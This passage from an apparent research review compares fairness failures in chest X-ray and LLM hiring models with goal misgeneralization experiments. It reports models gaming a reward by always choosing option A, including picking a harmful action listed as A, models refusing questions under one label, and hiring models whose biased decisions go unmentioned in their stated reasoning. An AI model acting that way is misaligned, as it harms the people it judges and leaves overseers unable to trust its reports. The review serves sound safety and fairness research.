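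The study has other limits. All its data are retrospective, and no doctor acted on the models' answers. Software extracted the Boston labels from radiologists' reports, so a gap can partly reflect errors in the labels. Only the Boston and Californian collections record race, so half of the 16 correlations, including the −0.50, use data from only one outside hospital. For the other half, the researchers merged several collections whose patients differ greatly. One of the Maryland collections contributed nearly 40% of the outside X-rays of patients aged 18 to 40, but just over 1% of those of patients over 80. A gap between age groups in the merged data could therefore partly reflect differences between hospitals.

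### Follow-up studies

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect of merging can be. The team built 117 chest X-ray models on nine publicly available image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. They compared how often each model raised a false alarm in different racial groups. When they pooled the Boston and Californian patients, the median gap between racial groups was 21 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition, compared with 12 within Boston and 6 within California.

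The models and their thresholds were identical in the two hospitals, so the difference between 12 and 6 is evidence that fairness depends on the setting. A typical model tested only in California would have seemed about twice as fair as it was in Boston. The shift was milder than in most deployments because the training data included X-rays from both places.

Their main finding was that within each hospital, no model's AUROC differed significantly between racial groups, but 107 of the 117 models had significantly different false alarm rates in Boston, and 54 did in California. A model raises an alarm if an X-ray's score is above a threshold, which was the same for everyone. So the models seemed to rank patients about equally well within each group, but some groups' scores were higher overall. The tests could have missed a moderate difference in AUROC, up to about 0.08 in Boston. Still, the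 result suggests another reason why accuracy transferred in Yang and colleagues' study but fairness did not, which is that only their measure of fairness depends on a threshold.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before they retrain a model. That would take much less work than retraining. But the intensive-care correction also adjusted predictions after training, and it backfired, so a hospital would probably need to set such thresholds with data from its own patients.

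Other tests on outside patients have had mixed results. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction from non-contrast chest computed tomography* describes a model for detecting weak hearts in chest scans. Its accuracy varied across groups in a similar way at two hospitals, and at both it was highest for men and for patients aged 65 and over. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports larger gaps in missed diagnoses on Spanish X-rays. The gap between men and women exceeded 5 points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults exceeded 20 points for 45 of them. These gaps don't show that anything failed to transfer, because there was no matching test at the source.

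### Choosing a model for an unseen hospital

A developer with no data from the next hospital must still choose a model. Yang and colleagues excluded models with poor accuracy, then compared eight rules for choosing among the rest using only Boston data. They judged each rule by how much the chosen model's fairness gap in the new data exceeded that of the fairest model available. They averaged this difference over 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and patient grouping.

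Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information worked better, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The researchers measured this information by keeping a trained model fixed and training a simple predictor to guess the patient's age group, race or sex from the model's internal numbers. Worse guesses meant that the model encoded less. Of the six training methods, one designed to remove such information had the smallest average gap in the new data.

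One explanation is that models use demographic information as a shortcut. If older patients in Boston more often have enlarged hearts, a model can give a higher score for that condition to anyone who looks old, which will cause errors wherever the link between age and disease is different. In Boston, the models that encoded more demographic information did tend to have larger fairness gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five examples the researchers highlight.

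Luck is another possible explanation. When many models are compared, the one with the smallest measured gap probably got that result partly through luck with the test patients, and that luck does not carry over to a new hospital. How much a model encodes can be measured on all patients, so luck affects that measure less. The evidence for the rule is also weaker than the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. A rank test on 42 settings could not produce a p-value that small, so it presumably comes from comparing a thousand random resamples of those settings, and more resampling would have made it even smaller.

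Two studies from 2026 tested the idea behind the rule, with conflicting results. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removed information about one patient characteristic at a time from six models' representations of Boston X-rays and measured how much AUROC fell. Sex was the easiest characteristic to read from the representations, but removing it lowered AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, but removing it lowered AUROC by 0.018, the most of any characteristic. A model can therefore encode a characteristic strongly but hardly use it. When they removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together, the gaps between sexes and between age groups did not shrink.

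Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found that removing demographic information did help with age. They erased sex, race and age from representations of the Californian X-rays so that a simple linear predictor could no longer recover them. The gap in missed illness between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 points to 5.4 with one encoder, but only from 13.6 to 10.1 with another. They did not try the erasure on a Maryland collection, where the gaps followed a different pattern, and they chose not to pool the two collections.

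The two findings may not conflict. Kim and colleagues measured gaps in AUROC, while Askari and Golnari measured gaps in errors at a threshold. Erasing age could shift one group's scores relative to the threshold, changing which patients the model misses without changing how well it ranks patients within each group. Neither study tested a corrected model at a new hospital, so neither tests the rule.

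*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (2025) compares models with and without group information under distribution shift. Removing this information helped more where groups are easy to tell apart in the images. There, it raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group and left accuracy about the same for the others. If that holds in real hospitals, choosing the model that encodes the least group information should help more with a characteristic that is easy to see in an X-ray, such as sex, than with one that is hard to detect.

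## Hiring decisions by language models in simple and realistic tests

The medical models may have failed some patients because they had learned too little about them. A language model that screens job applicants can interpret a resume correctly and still be unfair, because the applicant's name can affect its decision despite an instruction to ignore it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions worked in a simple test but not in a more realistic one.

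### Two versions of a hiring test

The researchers asked models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They gave each of up to 120 real resumes to a model several times, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, so any systematic difference in interview rates had to come from those changes. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another prohibited both favouring and disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups.

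In the simple test, the prompt contained little else. For the realistic test, Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. In some versions they also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The table gives results with Meta as the company and without the top-10% rule, averaged over the four instructions. The gap is the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points.

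| Model | Interviewed, simple | Gap, simple | Interviewed, Meta | Gap, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 0.5 | 83% | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 0.5 | 80% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 1.1 | 68% | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 1.1 | 59% | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | −0.7 | 53% | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 0.5 | 49% | 8.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 1.9 | 40% | 11.6 |

Under individual instructions, the racial gap reached 15 points. The models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same directions. The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity from Meta's page, which they had suspected was the cause. Gemini's racial gap was 11 points even under the instruction that ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups.

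The table suggests a partial explanation. The models that interviewed the fewest candidates in the realistic test tended to have the largest gaps. When a model interviews nearly everyone, few decisions are close enough for a candidate's name to change the outcome, so a preference the model already has can go unnoticed.

This may also explain a result that Karvonen and Marks treat as unpredictable. When commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, the models given Meta's description interviewed 80% to 87% of candidates, and the racial gap was 4 points or less. With the top-10% rule added, they interviewed 20% to 62%, and the gap was 5 to 8 points.

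A stricter standard probably doesn't fully explain the larger gap, though. If a name multiplied a typical candidate's odds of an interview by the same factor in both tests, Mistral's gap would have roughly doubled as its interview rate fell from 87% to 40%, but it grew sixfold. Still, a safety test could have the same weakness as the simple hiring test if few of its scenarios are hard enough for an unwanted tendency to change what the model does.

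### Colleges and written reasons

Removing names from resumes would not have solved the problem. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line about belonging to an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory. All four open models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, by up to 7.6 points on average. A college signals other things too, such as prestige, so this is only indirect evidence that the models were responding to race. *Beyond the Name* (2026), which tested nine open models on 620 resumes without names, also found that the models could infer demographic information from other cues. It warns that some apparent bias comes from the answer format, for example when a model prefers whichever candidate appears in a certain position. That should matter less in Karvonen and Marks's tests, where the model judged one candidate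 at a time.

Reading the models' reasons did not expose the bias either. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision on 63 resumes changed with the name and pronouns, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It called one candidate with a Black woman's name "interview-worthy despite some format issues", but rejected the same resume under a White man's name, partly because its format was outdated.

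Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, partly replicated these findings with seven models and the same collection of resumes. The gaps favoured the same groups but were smaller, at 3 to 5 points. Models differed greatly in how often they mentioned race. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Written reasoning may therefore be a useful check on some models but nearly useless on others.

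### A closer comparison with safety

These experiments are the closest link between fairness research and safety research. They involve the same kind of system, including commercial models, and a similar method. Developers also use written instructions to make models behave safely, then test whether the models comply.

The failure also looks less like a loss of skill than the medical failures did, which weakens the objection that fairness and safety failures differ in kind. The hiring models could still assess a resume, but they acted on a preference that their instructions ruled out. Capability may play some part, since a page of company text could make a model follow an earlier instruction less reliably. That would explain why the instruction failed, but not why every model then favoured the same groups. Even so, a small bias in close decisions falls far short of competently pursuing an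 unintended goal.

Karvonen and Marks built both tests themselves. Their realistic prompts lacked detailed job descriptions and were not sampled from the prompts employers use, so the experiments can't show how often fairness in simple tests fails to carry over to real hiring.

### Tests of newer models

Tests of models from 2026 have found smaller gaps. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models matched pairs of profiles for 6,007 real US job postings, without any anti-bias instruction. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Later models either had no clear gap or favoured Black candidates by up to 3.0 points and women by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no clear gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that training against the older bias first overshot and then improved. This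 fits the pattern, but they did not test the effect of training directly.

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 real resumes on seven fixed criteria. Adding a candidate's gender, ethnicity or region of origin, or a name that suggested one of them, made no statistically significant difference to scores or ranks. But the models often gave the same resume a different score on a second run, which was enough to replace 30% of the candidates on Luna's top-five shortlists and 18% on Sol's. Noise this large can hide a bias in who reaches the shortlist, although a shift of more than about one point out of 100 in the average score would probably have been visible.

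Neither study included a description of company culture or a top-10% rule, so they can't show whether the newer models would pass Karvonen and Marks's realistic test. The older models also did well in a simple test. The format of the task also affected results in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on anonymised resumes. Results were further from the paper's fairness ideal when models scored candidates for a shortlist than when they compared two directly. Asking for reasons tended to increase bias in that study, though the effect varied between models. Karvonen and Marks found that asking for reasons mostly removed the gap until they added the top-10% rule.

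### Less studied biases

Karvonen and Marks infer that if biases that developers have worked to remove can return so easily, biases that receive less attention probably persist too. Arcuschin and colleagues tested this by having a language model read a few applications and propose features that might affect decisions. For each feature, they created versions of each application with and without it and counted how often the decision changed. They reported a feature only if it had a significant effect and the model rarely cited it in its reasoning.

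Some models showed less-studied biases. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points in hiring, although the job description didn't mention languages. Three models favoured loan applicants with better English by 2 to 5 points, and two favoured those who wrote more formally by 3 to 4 points. But each of these effects appeared in at most three of the seven models, and they were not consistent across kinds of decision. Some may be defensible, since an employer could reasonably value a second language.

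The study did not compare simple prompts with realistic ones, so it doesn't show that a simple test would also miss less studied biases. Instructions and training may have suppressed the racial gap in the simple test. If nobody has tried to suppress a preference for formal writing, a simple test for it might well find it, so the greater risk with less studied biases is probably that nobody tests for them.

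Training against one bias can also make another worse. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) fine-tuned three small models to prefer correct answers to questions about gender, then tested them on questions about other characteristics from the same benchmark. Half of the questions are ambiguous. One mentions a male and a female preschool teacher and asks which is a good teacher, and the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

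Overall accuracy rose for every characteristic in all three models. But on the ambiguous questions, accuracy on physical appearance fell by 11.0 points in Mistral, 14.3 in Llama and 2.4 in Qwen. Llama also lost 4.0 points on disability and 5.6 on sexual orientation. A developer who checked only the overall scores would have missed this spillover.

The spillover was not mainly harmful, though. All three models improved on ambiguous questions about race. Lower accuracy means only that a model named someone when it should have declined to, not necessarily the person a stereotype would suggest. Half of the training questions had a definite answer, which may have made the models more likely to name someone.

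### Editing a model's activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's internal computation. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, so activations for text about women lie further along it than activations for text about men, or the reverse. The edit has four steps.

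1. Run the model on synthetic texts about people from two groups, such as Black and White applicants, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Find where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model screens resumes, replace every activation v with v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

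Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction. If the group averages lie at 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4, and the edit moves an activation at 5.5 to 4. Every candidate then has the same value along that direction, so the model can't use that direction to tell the groups apart. The researchers applied this edit to the race and gender directions at every layer. In early trials, they removed the component along each direction entirely, which left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

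The directions came from short synthetic texts, so applying them to real resumes with company descriptions tested whether they would transfer. The edit did well, leaving average gaps that were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5 across the four open models, including in the college test. These averages slightly understate the gaps, because gaps in opposite directions under different instructions cancel out. Under individual instructions, gaps of up to 5.4 points remained.

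The edit lowered scores on a broad multiple-choice exam of general ability by amounts ranging from 0.1 points for Mistral to 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. It could also change interview rates for all groups. In the Meta test, Gemma-3 12B chose to interview 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both afterward.

Karvonen and Marks cite a less encouraging result from two smaller models. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) found 500 directions in Gemma 2B's activations that carried information about race when the model made university admissions decisions. Replacing each applicant's values along these directions with the average across races reduced their measure of bias by more than half. Editing the same directions also reduced bias in hiring decisions. But when the prompt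 listed an applicant's details as bullet points instead of in sentences, the edited model rejected almost everyone. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the edit did no better than giving every applicant the same averaged activations.

The studies differ in the size of the models, the number of directions and the variety of texts used to find them, and nobody has shown which difference matters. *DSO* (2025) reports that existing methods of adjusting activations struggle to produce equal outcomes across groups. Chand, Baca and Ferrara, in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), tested several methods, including edits to activations, and found that reducing a targeted bias can worsen others. Karvonen and Marks measured only race and gender bias, so their edit may have worsened other biases without their noticing.

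### Internal and behavioural measures

Some evidence supports relying on a model's internals more than on its outputs. The activation edit transferred where instructions did not, and choosing chest X-ray models by their internals worked better on average than choosing them by their measured gaps. Internal measures might also catch a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. But two studies that used internals for different purposes, on very different systems, can't establish a general rule. Karvonen and Marks also needed a behavioural test, measuring interview rates after the edit, to know that it had worked.

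Editing activations is also different from using them to predict behaviour, which a verifier would need to do. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or White people. The model approved about 27% of each group, even though the difference between the groups' activations grew through most of its layers. When the researchers greatly amplified this difference and added it to the activations for approved applications with White-associated names, the model denied nearly all of them.

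The output test missed this sensitivity in Gemma-3 12B, the same model that had a 10-point gap in Karvonen and Marks's realistic test. That gap favoured Black candidates, whereas in the mortgage experiment, pushing activations toward those typical of Black applicants led to denials. Someone who used the mortgage result to predict hiring decisions would have expected a bias in the wrong direction. The internal difference also grew in the other two models that Tripathy and Buckmann examined, and both treated the groups equally in their outputs. Its presence alone may therefore not distinguish models that will be unfair in use from those that won't.

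Karvonen and Marks looked for a more useful predictor. Models seemed more biased in realistic tests if features related to race or gender at an early layer had more influence on their decisions. But the researchers could not consistently predict which anti-bias instructions would fail. They also caution that they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, so the pattern might be due to chance.

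## Experiments on agents that keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal

The hiring models' bias changed only close decisions, but other experiments have produced systems that skilfully pursue the wrong goal in almost everything they do. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world. The spheres had to be visited in a particular order, which was different each time. The agent got a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a bot that knew the order often went round with the agent, and the agent learned to follow it.

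Shah and colleagues then turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the bot with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still steered around obstacles well, but it followed the bot and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent received its penalties as input, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot.

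The upside-down view caused a capability failure, because the agent no longer did anything coherent. With the misleading bot, the agent kept its skills but used them to follow its partner. This was goal misgeneralization, because following the partner had matched the intended goal only in training.

### Definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first experiments designed to show this failure. By their definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it scores poorly in a new environment but still acts as if it were pursuing some goal. To make "as if" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward function R:

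p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R),

where the sum runs over all the reward functions the agent might be pursuing and η(R) is how plausible each one was beforehand. The other, p_dev(τ), is the same kind of average over "devices", fixed rules that turn each observation into an action without any goal. If the score is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

The researchers checked this definition in a small grid world, on paths they had generated to imitate each kind of failure. The calculation gave a probability of over 99.9% that a goal-directed agent had produced a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and 7% for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The calculation requires a list of every goal the agent might have and quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, so in their main experiments the researchers inferred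 the goal from what the agent did.

Shah and colleagues' definition covers any system that learns, not only agents trained by reinforcement learning. It adds the condition that the system must be able to do the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a small adjustment, such as a better prompt or brief fine-tuning, would get it to do the task well. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

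### The experiments of 2022

Langosco and colleagues studied small neural networks that played arcade-like games. AI has changed a lot since then, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses their coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only when it reaches a coin. The researchers trained it on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ran past the coin.

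Some coins lie on the agent's route, so it will collect a few by accident. To find out how many, the researchers calculated how often the agent would have hit an invisible coin. It hit real coins somewhat more often than that, so the coin may have influenced it slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method and found that the agent hit visible and invisible coins at almost the same rate.

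This behaviour fits the goal of running to the right, but it also fits the goal of reaching the wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward, which guides the agent's training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So two parts of one small network, the one that chooses actions and the one that estimates reward, had learned different wrong goals.

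In the keys and chests experiment, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed and half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which only displayed how many it held. That looks more like a misunderstanding of the game than a goal, so even in a designed experiment it can be hard to tell a failure of skill from a wrong goal.

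A language-model agent has since shown a milder version of the same distraction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. When the key opened nothing, the agent succeeded less often than in otherwise identical grids without a key.

Shah and colleagues also produced goal misgeneralization without reinforcement learning. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each example, the computer asked for the values of exactly two unknown variables and then gave the answer. Gopher correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it generated the question "What's 6?" before giving the correct answer, 8. It could do the arithmetic,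 but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question first.

### How many exceptions a wrong goal can survive

More varied training often prevents these failures. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

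Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how common such exceptions need to be. A level separates two goals if the best way to pursue the wrong one is not the best way to pursue the right one. If scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels separate the goals, an agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal gets the best possible score on the other 99%, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best. A training procedure that accepts any agent within 0.01 of the best may therefore accept this one. If 90% of levels in deployment separate the goals and the agent loses more than 0.8 on each, its average there is more than 0.72 below the best. The researchers prove a general version of this result, which shows that ordinary training can produce such an agent but does not establish that it will.

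In one experiment, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese, which was usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner even when the cheese wasn't there, until about 10% of training levels placed it elsewhere. A second game, with keys and chests, required about the same share of unusual levels. In a third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough to move the cheese off the dish in 1% of training levels. The agents that failed had kept their skills, since they still did well on ordinary levels and skilfully pursued the wrong goal on the others.

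The same arithmetic applies to tests. If the two goals lead to different behavior in 1% of levels, a random test of 100 levels has a 37% chance of including none of those levels, and an agent with the wrong goal could then get a perfect score. In the original CoinRun experiment, the coin was at the far right of every source level. Agents that pursued the coin and agents that ran right would have passed an in-distribution test equally often, so a pass would have been no evidence about which kind the developer had.

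Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to search for levels where the agent has high regret and train on those more often. Regret is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on exactly the levels that separate the goals, so those levels become more common in training. The researchers prove that if this search worked perfectly and training brought the agent's worst regret close to the minimum, the agent would do nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available levels.

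Real methods only approximate this. The most advanced one largely avoided the failure in all three games, even when the two goals called for different behavior in only one training level in 100,000, but the researchers had to give it the best possible score for each level. When it had to estimate those scores in the keys and chests game, it did worse than ordinary training. If no training level separated the goals, the methods failed unless they could create such levels by editing existing ones. They also depend on a correct reward in the unusual levels. A game's designer can supply that reward, but for a language model somebody would have to judge correctly what it should do in cases nobody had thought of.

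### Versions with language models

Two studies from 2026 trained language models by reinforcement learning and then tested whether good behaviour carried over.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model that would fail. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on transcripts of two characters responding to school science questions. Every question began with a label, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The fine-tuned model responded as each character about half the time and got 40% of the questions right under either label.

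The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, about the same as the original Gemma model's. Accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero, because the model now almost always responded as Alice and refused to answer them. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

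The questions were the same under both labels, so the model still had the knowledge it needed. It would have passed any test that used only label A, even though it refused every question labelled B. But Barzdukas and colleagues had trained the model to refuse under one label whenever it answered under the other. Their result shows that training can raise a score by selecting a pattern of behaviour that the model already has and that is bad elsewhere. It does not show that ordinary models have such patterns, and the researchers describe their setup as artificial.

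The models in the other study began with no such pattern. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained ten models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the model chose A 94% of the time, up from 26%.

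The models also wrote out their reasoning, which helps to distinguish a wrong goal from a lost skill. The Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 26% of the time after this training, compared with 67% after training on shuffled options, a loss of 41 points. By a simple comparison of numbers, its reasoning reached the correct solution but it chose a wrong option in 29% of answers, compared with 0.2% after training on shuffled options. When another language model judged the reasoning, the figures were 43% and 11%. Both methods show an increase of about 30 points, so most of the lost accuracy came from how the model chose an answer rather than how it solved the problem.

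The same comparison explains less of the drop in accuracy for Llama 3.1-8B. Its accuracy fell by 51 points, but the two measures of correct reasoning with a wrong choice were only 15 and 27 points higher than after training on shuffled options. The rest of the drop might be lost skill, or the model might have stopped working problems out properly because the training did not reward correct reasoning.

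Continued training on shuffled options made some models behave much like those that had never seen the biased problems. By Shah and colleagues' definition, this suggests that those models had been able to do the task all along. Other models still chose A too often. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not learn the shortcut from the biased problems, though Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine which models are vulnerable.

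The habit also affected choices unrelated to maths. The researchers gave the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a choice between a harmful action and honest work. After the biased training, it chose the harmful action 84% of the time when that was option A but never when it was option B. This result comes from one prompt and one small model, but it shows how a harmless-looking shortcut could produce an unsafe choice in a setting the training never covered.

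### Underspecification as a common cause

In CoinRun and the maths problems, the training data did not determine which behaviour the system would learn. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this is a major reason why many kinds of model fail in use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out source data, even if those models behave differently elsewhere. Stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one behaviour, can reveal these differences.

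One of their experiments used BERT, an early language model. They trained five copies from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The resulting 100 models differed only in the random numbers used during training. Their accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%.

The stress test used sentences with a pronoun that could refer to a person named by profession or to somebody else, such as "The mechanic called the customer because she had finished the repair." The rest of the sentence makes clear who is meant, so the pronoun's gender should not matter. The researchers measured how much it mattered for each profession, then correlated that effect with the actual share of women in the profession in the United States. All the models relied on the stereotype to some extent, but the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

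Accuracy barely predicted which models these were. The rank correlation between accuracy and reliance on the stereotype was 0.08, and the data were consistent with values from −0.13 to 0.28. A developer who picked the most accurate of the 100 models would have learned very little about how it treated gender.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a shortcut improves the score on source data. In one collection of skin photographs, for example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious moles, and the marks carried information that the pictures alone may not have contained. Any model with the best possible score on those photographs would have to use the ink, so retraining would not help. When the problem is underspecification, a model without the defect can score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favors it.

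Retraining a model several times and comparing the copies can reveal underspecification, but it would probably have missed the problem in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained agents from different random starts, and the agents consistently ran right. Running right and reaching the coin earned the same reward during training, but the training method favoured running right. The researchers suggest that agents often learn the wrong goal because it depends on simpler features or provides more frequent reward. Agreement between copies is therefore not evidence that they have learned the intended goal.

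*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a more general proof that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. Like Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, the proof shows that this failure is possible, but not how likely a particular training method is to produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

### The comparison with fairness

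Fairness failures and goal misgeneralization can both result from a shortcut that stops working in deployment. Shah and colleagues count some failures of medical classifiers as goal misgeneralization. One skin model was more likely to classify a mole as malignant if the photograph included a ruler. An X-ray model predicted pneumonia more often for images from hospitals with sicker patients. A chest X-ray model that uses signs of age as a shortcut would be a similar case.

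Underspecification could also explain Yang and colleagues' finding that accuracy carried over to new hospitals more consistently than fairness did. Developers train and select models for accuracy, which may leave fairness to chance. D'Amour and colleagues found a hint of this in ten copies of a skin-condition model that differed only in their random starting points. Accuracy on one skin type varied more between copies than sampling noise would easily explain, though they call this result exploratory.

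But a fairness gap can open even when a model has no goal and its behaviour does not change. In the earlier example of mild and severe cases, only the mix of patients changed. That model had not learned a shortcut, so a stress test for shortcuts would have found nothing.

The CoinRun agent did not change its rule either, since it ran right in both training and testing. But an observer can see its mistake in a single level, if it runs past a coin it could easily have reached. A developer can therefore look for a wrong goal by inventing a few well-chosen situations. Measuring a fairness gap takes many representative cases, because no single patient can reveal it.

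"Competence survives" also means different things in the two cases. When fairness fails and accuracy holds, the model still does well on the measure it was trained for, so an accuracy check in deployment would not reveal the problem. When a goal misgeneralizes, the agent keeps its skills but scores lower on the training reward, so a developer who could measure that reward in deployment would notice. A wrong goal in a game, where the score is always available, is therefore easier to detect than a fairness gap. Measuring reward may help much less with a language model, because scoring every response would be expensive.

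Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. The sphere-visiting agent did worse than random movement because it was good at following. A more accurate medical classifier is not usually more harmful in this way, though its errors may still fall unfairly on one group.

Fairness failures therefore support the fairly general claim that a good score on source data doesn't establish a model's other properties. They provide much less evidence about how often training produces a wrong goal, because some fairness gaps come from population changes or too little data on one group, and an agent's goal need not depend on either.

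### Objections to the experiments

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization to be weak. She found only demonstrations, with no failures of deployed systems and no harm in the real world. Some of the demonstrations relied on crude differences between training and testing, such as cheese that was always in the same corner during training. Shah and colleagues had also acknowledged that their examples give little evidence of how likely the failure is in practice, because they had designed many of them to fail.

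Abdel Sadek and colleagues later showed that a wrong goal can survive even when the training data include cases where it conflicts with the intended goal, so the failure does not require a perfect correlation between the two. Mishra and colleagues produced the failure in language models, with accurate rewards and without planting the bad behaviour beforehand. But training on maths questions whose answer is always A is about as crude as training in a maze where the cheese is always in one corner. None of these experiments measured how often wrong goals appear in systems that people use.

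Hadshar also objected that researchers can only observe behaviour, so they cannot know what goal a system has learned, if it has one at all. A written chain of reasoning doesn't fully solve this, because it is also an output. She considers the reply that the distinction may not matter, because if a system acts as though it had the wrong goal, the consequences are the same whatever is happening inside it. That seems right for harm that has already happened, but less so for prediction. "Run right" and "go to the wall" fitted the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well until the researchers made the wall passable. Anyone predicting what a system will do in an unfamiliar setting still needs to choose between such descriptions.

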